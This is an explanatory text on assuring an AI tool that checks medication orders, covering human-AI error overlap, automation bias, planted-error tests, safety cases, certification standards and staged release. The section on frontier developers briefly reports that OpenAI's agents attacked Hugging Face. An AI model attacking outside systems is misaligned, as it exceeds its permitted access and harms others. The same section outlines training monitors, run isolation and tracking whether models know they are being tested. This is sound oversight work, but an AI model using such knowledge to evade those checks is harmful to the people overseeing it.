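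For the medication tool, the second check should therefore use different information as well as a different model. A second photograph from another angle might correct a misreading caused by glare. Looking up the strength by barcode would be even better.

### People as reviewers

Some of the best evidence for combining people with models comes from medical diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined about 40,000 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, which the researchers attribute to physicians and models making different errors. The physicians and models diagnosed the cases separately, so neither could copy the other's mistakes, whereas a pharmacist who sees the tool's answer before she decides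 could copy its mistakes.

The results for forecasting are less encouraging. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, measuring each error as an amount, such as 10 points too high. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on general forecasting questions and 0.216 on questions about the results of social science experiments.

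Combining two forecasts helps less when their errors are positively correlated. If the true value is 40, a person says 50 and the model says 52, their average is 51, slightly worse than the person's own forecast. If the model says 30, the errors cancel. A person who knew exactly how accurate the model was could still give its forecast the right weight. Byun and Wilder prove that without this knowledge, a person can be sure of benefiting from uncorrelated or negatively correlated errors if the model is at least somewhat informative. With positively correlated errors, that guarantee requires a sufficiently informative model and sufficiently poor human forecasts.

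They also tried to make the models' errors more different, for example by asking for contrarian reasoning. The correlation became negative in only one case, on the social science experiments, and the combined forecast improved slightly. The 0.963 needs some caution because the average squared error of the human forecasts was 0.514. If these were probabilities for yes-or-no questions, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts or the questions must have been unusual.

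A reviewer can also adopt the machine's errors, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, they often missed it, although people without the aid noticed it on their instruments. They also followed wrong advice that their instruments contradicted. In the hospital, a pharmacist might not look closely at an order because the tool raised no alarm, or might approve 6,000 mg because the tool marked it as safe.

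Shi, Christ and colleagues found signs of the same problem with current models. In one version of their study, people saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. In another, Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in most of them.

| | Claude's three answers | Gemini's divided questions |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy where the model alone was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
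| People's accuracy where the model alone was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the model alone was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7% with Claude's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. An assessor who looked only at these totals wouldn't notice that people had stopped correcting many of the model's errors. Offering people a list of answers didn't prevent this. On one set of questions about deception, when Claude's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. The study can't prove that the help caused the change, because the records don't show that people were assigned to the versions at random.

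When people get AI help may also affect how much their errors overlap. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans in two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the novices to have an AI system's help during training, during diagnosis, during both or during neither. Help during training made the novices more accurate, even when they later worked without it. But it also led them to share more errors than help during diagnosis did, so a second novice's opinion added less.

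In the other experiment, novices who had the AI's help on earlier diagnoses did better on later ones without it, and they shared fewer errors. He and colleagues measured the errors people shared with each other, not those they shared with the AI. The result gives the hospital a reason to be careful about two pharmacists who learned the job from the same tool, because they may look like two independent checks but miss the same orders.

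### Planting known errors

The hospital can measure directly how many of the tool's errors its pharmacists would miss. The assessor first collects real cases in which the tool passed a dangerous order as safe, along with the tool's explanations. These errors should be rare, so most will have to come from the deliberately difficult tests. Invented errors are a poor substitute because they will probably resemble mistakes that people already expect.

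The assessor then copies these cases into the pharmacists' normal queue, with new names and dates. The pharmacists should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when or which ones. A colleague keeps the list and cancels any planted order before it reaches a patient. The result is the reviewer's miss rate on the tool's errors (r), and the combined failure rate is:

combined miss rate = m × r

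Here m is the tool's own miss rate. If the tool just meets its limit of 1 in 1,000 dangerous orders, the hospital can expect these results from its 1,825 dangerous orders a year:

| Pharmacist's miss rate on the tool's errors | Combined miss rate | Dangerous orders missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | One every five and a half years |
| 40% | 1 in 2,500 | One every 16 months |

Suppose the pharmacist misses 10% of all dangerous orders but 40% of those that the tool passes. A hospital that used the 10% figure would underestimate by a factor of four how often both miss the same dangerous order. Yet the correlation between her errors and the tool's would be only 0.03, because the tool errs so rarely. A supplier could truthfully describe these errors as "almost uncorrelated". When errors are rare, the assessor should therefore ask for the reviewer's miss rate on the tool's errors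 instead of a correlation.

The formula assumes that nobody overrules the tool when it correctly blocks a dangerous order. If the pharmacist wrongly released 1 in 500 of these, she would add about 2 misses per 1,000 dangerous orders, twice as many as the tool makes by itself. The assessor should also plant some correctly blocked orders and count how many she releases.

The number of planted errors also matters. If she misses 10 out of 100, the 95% upper bound on her miss rate is about 16%. If she misses 2 out of 20, which is also 10%, the bound is about 28%. A hospital that plants one error every two days needs almost seven months to reach 100. Planting them faster would make her more alert than usual. Even at one every two days, she would see far more errors than the two or so real ones she would normally see in a year, so her true miss rate may be higher than the test shows.

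The same test can measure automation bias. The assessor randomly shows some of the planted orders with the tool's answer and others without it. If the pharmacist misses 40% with the answer and 15% without it, seeing the answer accounts for 25 percentage points. The assessor can then repeat the test with the pharmacist calculating the dose before she sees the answer, to measure how much that helps.

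Backup models and programs can take the test too. Suppose the pharmacist misses 40 of 100 planted errors, and the assessor runs three possible backups on the same 100 (invented results):

| Backup | Errors caught out of 100 | Errors caught out of the pharmacist's 40 misses | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second call to the same tool | 17 | 4 | 36 |
| Another company's model | 70 | 12 | 28 |
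| Program that uses the barcode | 55 | 30 | 10 |

The other company's model catches the most errors, but the pharmacist would catch most of them anyway. The program catches fewer in total, but far fewer errors get past both it and the pharmacist. With the program as a backup, the combined miss rate would fall from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 10,000, if someone acts on every alarm. The assessor should also count each backup's false alarms on ordinary orders, because a pharmacist who sees too many will start to ignore alarms.

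## Building the assurance case and meeting certification rules

The hospital now has a precise claim, a sampling test, a program that adds up doses, and a count of how many of the tool's errors the pharmacist misses. None of these alone justifies using the tool. An assurance case combines them into an argument that an outsider can follow and challenge. The hospital's safety committee can use it to decide whether to adopt the tool, and a regulator may ask for something similar before issuing a certificate.

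### The parts of an assurance case

A safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, is commonly defined as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment" (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). A case for using a system on one hospital's wards therefore doesn't automatically cover using it on another's.

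The claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the tool passes at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous orders as safe". Evidence is a fact, such as a test result, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Assumptions are statements that the argument relies on without proving, for example that the product database lists the right strength for every tablet.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument, such as incident records showing that the tool passed six dangerous orders last month. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. For instance, if the supplier trained the model on the test orders, the tool may still be good, but its test results are no longer evidence of that.

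Engineers often draw the assurance case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with claims in rectangles, argument steps in parallelograms and evidence in circles. A hollow diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

### A short case for the medication tool

Suppose the hospital's main claim is that at most 1 in 2,000 dangerous orders gets past both the tool and the pharmacist. With 1,825 dangerous orders a year, that is slightly less than one a year. The case might have six branches:

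| Claim | Evidence it needs | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hospital's list of dangerous errors is complete | A review in which pharmacists, doctors and nurses rank each error by harm | The list omits orders that the tool silently drops from the queue |
| 2. The tool passes at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous orders | No misses in 2,995 randomly drawn dangerous orders | The sample contains only errors that pharmacists noticed |
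| 3. No ward or type of order has a much higher miss rate | Separate results for each ward, for abbreviations and for poor photographs | A ward starts using a new abbreviation |
| 4. The program adds up every dose correctly | A proof or full review of the program's code | The program takes the strength from the tool's reading instead of the barcode |
| 5. The pharmacist catches at least half of the dangerous orders that the tool passes | No more than 40 misses among 100 planted errors | She knew which week the test would take place |
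| 6. The wards use the version that the hospital tested | A fixed version number and a record of every change | The supplier replaces the model without notice |

The hospital should try to resolve each defeater and record how. For the second branch, it could run the tool on dangerous orders that pharmacists had approved. If the tool misses these so often that its overall miss rate exceeds the limit, the claim fails and the hospital has to change the tool or the limit.

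The second and fifth claims do not prove the main one, even though half of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 2,000, because the pharmacist might release orders that the tool has correctly blocked. If she released 1 in 500 of them, the total would rise to about 2.5 misses per 1,000 dangerous orders, five times the limit. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that each step in a case should be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true too. To meet that standard, this case needs a seventh claim, that the pharmacist almost never releases correctly blocked orders, and evidence for it.

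Deductive steps don't remove doubt. They move it into the supporting claims, where a reviewer can see it. The doubts also add up. Suppose the committee gives each of the seven claims a 95% probability of being true. The probability that all seven are true could be as low as:

1 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.65

Suppose a committee is 95% confident in each of the seven claims that an assurance case depends on. If the claims are independent, the probability that all seven are true is about 70% (0.95⁷). To be sure of at least 95% confidence in the whole case, the committee would need its average doubt about each claim to be no more than about 0.7%. It should therefore be suspicious of a case that draws a very confident conclusion from many moderately well-supported claims.

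### The AMLAS method

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component, such as the network that reads labels in the hospital example. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a section of the argument. Engineers can return to an earlier stage when they discover a problem.

In Stage 1, engineers set the scope by starting from the hazards of the whole system and deciding which safety requirements the component must meet. If a barcode program also checks the strength, they can set less strict requirements for the network. They also have to consider human reviewers and their automation bias.

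In stage 2, they make these requirements measurable. For a self-driving car, "identify pedestrians at the crossing" might become a rule that the box the network draws around a person must be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit. The requirements must cover performance and robustness, which here means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. They must also address the outputs that affect safety. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph. Similarly, a hospital could set a stricter limit for reading 500 mg as 50 mg, which hides an overdose, than for reading 50 mg as 500 mg, which causes a false alarm.

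Stage 3 concerns data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. They also cite a study of eye disease in which three specialists labelled the images. The model made 30% fewer errors when the researchers used labels the specialists had settled by adjudication instead of by majority vote.

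In stage 4, developers train the model, justify their choices and test it on data they set aside. AMLAS uses an example from retinal disease to show why an error rate isn't enough. A model and eight specialists each sorted the same patients into four levels of urgency, and the researchers counted each kind of error separately. The model classed urgent patients as routine 13 times, while one of the specialists did so 20 times, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would not show.

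The engineers who verify the model in stage 5 should be sufficiently independent of its developers, who must not see the verification data. The verification engineers have to check every safety requirement by testing, formal proof or both. If a network that predicts stopping distances is safe at all but three of the tested points, they may need more data around those three to find exactly where it fails. They must also show why any proof is relevant, since proving that a network is stable under tiny pixel changes is little evidence of how it performs in rain.

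In Stage 6, engineers put the component into the larger system and test it in realistic operating scenarios. They record erroneous behaviour and show that the system still meets its safety requirements. For the hospital, this means testing the label reader with the ward's real cameras, prescribing software and pharmacists.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system and reports that the whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

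AMLAS only partly fits large transformers. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples and then stays fixed. A language model learns mostly from unlabelled text, and the hospital usually can't inspect that text or the training process. The hospital can do most of the work in stages 1, 2, 5 and 6 itself, but it needs the supplier's records for stages 3 and 4. If the supplier refuses to provide them, the hospital should mark the claims that depend on them as unsupported, because good test results don't show that the training data were sound. It should then decide whether its own tests are strong enough without those records.

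### Systems whose AI parts engineers can't trust alone

Bloomfield and Rushby take a more restrictive position in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that when a system requires very high confidence, testing is not enough, and engineers must also thoroughly understand the internal design and operation of its critical components. Although engineers can understand a short program this well by reading it, nobody can do the same with a network's billions of parameters.

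Bloomfield and Rushby's *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) applies the argument to perception. A self-driving car needs an accurate model of its surroundings, but it builds that model with machine learning, and on this view nobody can assure the model's accuracy. The paper's remedies are guards and defence in depth. A guard is a component that engineers understand and that checks or limits what the AI does. For example, a simple program with its own radar could brake whenever a solid object is within stopping distance, regardless of the network's output. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, as in Reason's Swiss cheese model.

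The paper also outlines how predictive processing might improve the system's model of its surroundings. The system predicts what its sensors will detect next and uses any mismatch to correct the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, therefore urge engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". In the hospital, the program that looks up the barcode and adds the doses is a guard. Its assurance doesn't depend on the language model as long as the program gets none of its inputs from the model.

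Their argument is strongest when the tolerated failure rate is extremely low. A good test sample can support the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000 even though nobody understands the network. A guard also needs a property that a simple program can check, such as a total dose. No simple program can check whether an explanation will mislead a pharmacist.

Where no guard is possible, the hospital can restrict what the tool's output is allowed to do, for example by letting it raise an alarm but never release an order. The pharmacist still checks every order, but the tool's misses can cause harm if automation bias leads her to check less carefully when there is no alarm. The assurance case must therefore include evidence about the pharmacist's behaviour as well as the software's.

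### The criticism that safety cases invite confirmation bias

In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who produced the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, treated the work largely as paperwork, and left about 40% of the hazards open.

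Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warns in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and give less weight to contrary evidence. She argues that safety engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

One reply is that the fault lies in how people write safety cases. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter, in plain language, and written by people who know how the system operates. Length matters because reviewers run out of time. Yu and colleagues mention that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and that this much material can lead reviewers to check the presentation instead of the argument.

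Another reply is to make the search for failures part of the case by requiring defeaters, but the case's author can manipulate this too. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and of confidence figures that create an illusion of rigour. A supplier might list 30 objections that are easy to answer, such as a power cut, and leave out the possibility that the model saw the test orders in training. The paper proposes keeping a record of why each defeater was included, the assumptions behind it and its possible severity. If someone dismisses a defeater, the record must also explain why, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

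Evidence on both sides comes mostly from accidents and professional experience rather than controlled comparisons. Defeaters answer part of Leveson's objection, but only if somebody has a reason to find serious ones. The hospital should give this job to a pharmacist and an engineer who had no part in choosing the tool, let them see the test data, and give them the authority to delay the tool's introduction.

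### Language models as reviewers

A language model could review a long assurance case in minutes. Yu and colleagues tested four models as reviewers of four published cases, including one for an infusion pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. The models reviewed each case on four criteria, such as whether the argument was understandable and whether it had defeaters. Repeating this five times with each of three kinds of instruction produced 960 reviews.

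One of the researchers then rated every review for how informative, factually coherent and useful it was. These are the average ratings, where 1 is best and 5 is worst:

| Model | Brief instructions | Step-by-step instructions | Steps and a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

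In the best reviews, DeepSeek-R1 found real gaps. In the infusion pump case, it identified an unsupported claim that the pump's designers had dealt with the risk of overdose, and it suggested suitable tests. In a case for a self-driving system, it identified two claims that relied on the same test logs, which might not be comprehensive enough to support both.

But every model missed some unsupported claims and reported problems that didn't exist. The infusion pump case used the label "G3" for two claims, only one of which lacked support, but Gemini reported that both did. The models also criticised documents they hadn't received. Human reviewers lose some time checking an invented problem, but a missed gap can leave the whole case without support at that point.

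The models also showed little agreement about quality. A version of kappa that measures agreement among several raters ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons. Their opinions may still have been close, because most of their average scores were near 3 out of 5 and kappa can be low when ratings vary little.

The study has no answer key, a single co-author gave the ratings, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. A hospital can test a model by removing the support for some claims in a copy of its own assurance case and counting how many of those gaps the model reports. The results so far justify using a model as an extra critic, but not counting its approval as evidence.

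### Standards for cars and aircraft

An assurance case is meant to persuade its readers, but certification also requires the maker to satisfy an authorised body. The rules differ by sector, and following many of the main documents on AI is voluntary.

ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, deals with systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough. For example, a camera system might classify a white lorry as bright sky even though no part is broken and the software has no bugs. Developers search for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that set off such behaviour. They also sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then use analysis and tests to reduce both known and unknown hazards. After release, the maker monitors vehicles on the road for unforeseen hazards.

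ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components in vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement to publish than a full ISO standard. Developers trace dangerous vehicle behaviour to shortcomings in the AI's outputs, set requirements for the data, and present an assurance argument supported by analysis and tests. They have to reconsider this argument when field data contradict it or when they retrain the model.

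UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The maker must present a safety case, and an independent assessor must review it, but the standard sets no minimum test score. Makers track measurements tied to claims in the case, such as the number of pedestrians the system fails to detect. They revise the case if a measurement crosses its threshold and assess the effects of every software change.

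A car maker could apply all three documents to a transformer, although none was written specifically for large ones. They work best for a defined function, such as detecting pedestrians, and are much less useful for a general model that can respond to almost any request.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with "Level 1" applications, in which AI assists a human. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's concept paper as the agency's first usable guidance for these applications. A second issue in 2024 extended the guidance to Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07.

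EASA asks for "learning assurance", evidence that the developer controlled the data and training and that the model performs well throughout a defined range of operating conditions. The model must not keep learning in flight, and later changes to it need approval like other changes to an aircraft's design. Two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have worked on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which also focuses on models that finish learning before use.

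A large language model is a poor fit for this approach because its supplier trained it on text from a huge range of sources, not on data selected for particular flight conditions. A small vision transformer that recognises runways would be much easier to approve, because its developer can state which runways, weather and camera positions the data cover.

### Medical devices and general functional safety

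In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on the whole lifecycle of AI-enabled medical devices. It applies to AI-enabled device software whatever the model's design, including transformers. The FDA recommends that makers describe the model and its data, report test results with their uncertainty and break them down by relevant patient groups, and plan how they will monitor performance after sale.

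For updates, makers can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, how they will be tested and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A supplier of the medication tool might plan to retrain its label reader whenever a manufacturer redesigns its packaging. It could release the new version only if that version caught all 2,995 dangerous orders in a fresh test set. Changing the language model in a way the plan didn't describe might need a new application, which is a problem for any device built on a commercial model whose developer updates it without notice.

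ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in safety-related systems of all kinds. As a technical report, it gives guidance, not requirements, so nobody can be certified against it. It sorts AI technology into three classes. In Class I, engineers can apply existing functional safety standards, such as IEC 61508. In Class II, they can't meet those standards in full, but extra methods can fill the gaps. In Class III, no known methods are sufficient.

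The report also considers the AI's role, since a component that makes decisions in a safety function needs far stronger evidence than one whose failure can't affect that function. A large transformer reading medication labels would probably be outside Class I, because engineers can't review it like an ordinary program. A simple supervising program could provide some of the missing protection, which is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's position.

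For updates, engineers analyse the effects of the change and repeat the affected tests, as is usual for safety-related systems. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a three-part technical specification meant to turn the guidance into requirements. A supplier who claims to meet it should therefore state which part and which edition.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI in certain regulated products. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having backups. The Act sets no numerical limit, so the hospital couldn't use it to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough.

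Providers show that a system meets these requirements through a conformity assessment. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, they assess their own systems. AI in products that already need outside approval goes through the product's existing procedure. If the medication tool is classed as a medical device that needs outside assessment, an approved body would check the AI requirements along with the medical ones. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of the Act's duties would not apply to them directly.

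A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA's change control plans take a similar approach to planned changes.

Harmonised standards should eventually provide more detail. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it can presume that their systems meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN and CENELEC, the responsible European standards bodies, missed their original 2025 deadline. Their first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management rather than accuracy. They then adopted faster procedures, hoping to make the main standards available by the end of 2026.

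The delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the high-risk duties. An amending law moved the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Hospitals that buy a tool before the duties apply can still write the same requirements into the contract.

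### General-purpose models and developers' safety cases

A supplier may build a medication tool on another company's general-purpose model. The AI Act has separate duties for the developers of such models. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. They must also report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require changes and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

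OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers these duties and those under California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models). Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. An audit of a developer can reveal weak safety procedures, but it can't establish how often a particular hospital tool misreads a label.

In June 2026, OpenAI called for a federal framework that would replace state laws on the frontier risks it covers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A government body would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block their release. OpenAI later proposed international standards that would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports. Neither proposal would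 amount to certification, because no authorised body would make a formal decision.

Developers have also begun to adopt the idea of safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a way for developers to explain why a model is safe enough to deploy in a given way. On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

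The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover this kind of training and not deployment. They include isolating the model from outside systems, keeping records of its actions that nobody can alter, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects dangerous behaviour. Developers would also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which matters to assessors who rely on test results.

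By November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. One difference from aviation is that OpenAI makes these decisions about its own models, while in aviation an outside authority decides whether the evidence is good enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare safety cases for frontier AI with established safety assurance and find limitations in the frontier versions.

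OpenAI's leaders later proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Even a verified figure would be an average over text, and two models with the same average could make very different errors on medication orders.

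### Which rules require error patterns

A supplier can report a low error rate without revealing that most of the errors occur on one ward. Several of the documents ask for more than a rate, but they differ in what they ask for and in legal force:

| Document | What developers have to examine besides an error rate | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Which outputs affect safety, and how they could fail | Voluntary guidance |
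| ISO 21448 | Conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Shortcomings in the AI's outputs that could cause dangerous behaviour | Voluntary specification |
| UL 4600 | Hazards, and field results that contradict the safety case | Voluntary standard |
| EASA's guidance | Performance across the defined operating conditions | Guidance and proposed specifications |
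| FDA draft guidance | Results for relevant groups of patients | Recommendations |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Ways in which the AI could cause a safety function to fail | Guidance without requirements |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Known and foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, and results for specific groups where appropriate | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 |

ISO 21448 gives car makers the clearest method for finding patterns of failure, because it requires them to ask what triggers each one. The AI Act will have the strongest legal force. Its Article 13 requires instructions that describe when accuracy may fall, and Article 14 requires providers to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. A hospital could use Article 13 to ask how the tool performs on abbreviations, creased labels and orders with two sources of paracetamol.

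None of these rules appears to require checking which cases people and the model both get wrong. A supplier could therefore meet them with good results for every group of patients, even if the pharmacist misses most of the remaining errors. The hospital's contract should require results for each order from both the tool and the pharmacists, and a new test with planted errors whenever the supplier changes the model.

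## Trying the system in restricted use

A tool that has passed its tests may still fail on wards whose cameras, labels or patients differ from those in the tests. Before full release, the hospital can look for such failures by first running the tool without showing staff its answers, then letting a small group use it under rules for when to stop.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, a fixed version of the system runs on live cases, but the staff who treat the patients don't see its answers, so it can't affect care. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, the trials vary widely in terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance exists.

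*The silent trial* reports a serious failure in a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. In earlier tests, the model ranked a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one 90% of the time. In a silent trial on live patients, this fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the proportion of left and right kidneys and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the figure was 85% to 91% on two further sets of live cases.

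A new image format would be very unlikely to reduce a specialist's accuracy to chance. Tests on old scans could have revealed part of the problem if someone had thought to mirror the images, convert them to another format or test each age group separately. The silent trial revealed the problem without anyone having to guess its cause in advance.

If the hospital runs its medication tool silently for 60 days and receives five dangerous orders a day, the tool will process 300 of them. If it misses none, the assessor can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 1%, which is ten times the limit. A tool that misses 1 in 200 dangerous orders would have a 22% chance of missing none in the trial, so the silent trial can't replace the sampling test.

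The trial gives much stronger evidence about failures that can affect any order. The tool will receive 60,000 orders in 60 days. If it returns an answer for every one, the rate at which it silently drops orders is probably below 1 in 20,000. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also recording missing data, delays, results for subgroups, and how often the model is used on patients it wasn't built for. At the hospital, such cases would include orders without a photograph and, if the tool handles only tablets, orders for infusions.

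To find the dangerous orders, a second pharmacist should check every order on which the tool and the first pharmacist disagree. She should do this the same day, because the tool may have detected an overdose that is about to reach a patient. She should also recheck a random sample of the orders that both passed, because otherwise the errors they both made will be counted as successes.

### Limited release and stopping rules

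A silent trial can't show how people respond to the answers. For example, *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can't directly establish whether a tool reduces staff workload. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore argues that a successful silent trial doesn't by itself justify live use. Each step towards full release should have acceptance criteria set in advance, named people in charge and a way to return to the old process.

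The hospital could copy how Penda, a Kenyan chain of clinics, released a language-model adviser. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to see the adviser's alerts. For the other half, the adviser ran silently, so Penda knew which alerts they would have seen. Penda also quickly reviewed any case in which a patient came to harm. Comparing the two groups can show whether the alerts add anything to what clinicians already do. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that people should have asked this about the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of severe infections, instead of asking only how accurate it was.

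*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting stopping criteria before a limited release. Suppose the hospital releases the tool on wards that together produce one dangerous order a day. Over 100 days, a tool that misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous orders has about a 10% chance of missing at least one and a 0.5% chance of missing two or more. The hospital could therefore pause the release after one miss until it knows the cause, and end it after two. A tool that missed 1 in 50 would have an 87% chance of triggering the pause and a 60% chance of ending the release.

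The rules should also account for severity. For example, the hospital might end the release at once if the tool passes a single order that could kill a patient. It should write the rules down before the release starts, because afterwards the people who want the tool can usually think of a reason why a particular miss shouldn't count.

### Driving: school buses

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, recalled its software because of a fault in how its cars responded to school buses. Drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on while its signals were still active. No collisions occurred. The software had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses.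 After an update dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes classed the car as being in the bus's way and drove past.

People also pass school buses illegally, presumably because they don't notice the signals or don't want to wait. But a person who had already stopped probably wouldn't drive past the bus to get out of its way. The update also put the same fault into 3,067 cars at once, unlike a single driver's bad habit.

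Waymo could probably have found the fault by comparing the old and new versions on the same school-bus scenes, because the feature had existed before and only the new version failed. Gradual release didn't reveal the fault in time, since Waymo deployed the update widely in mid-September and the first known incident happened on 22 September.

Waymo installed a repair in stages between 5 and 17 November, but violations continued. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in January. The car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the worker's error, but planting cases with known answers in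 the remote workers' queue might have.

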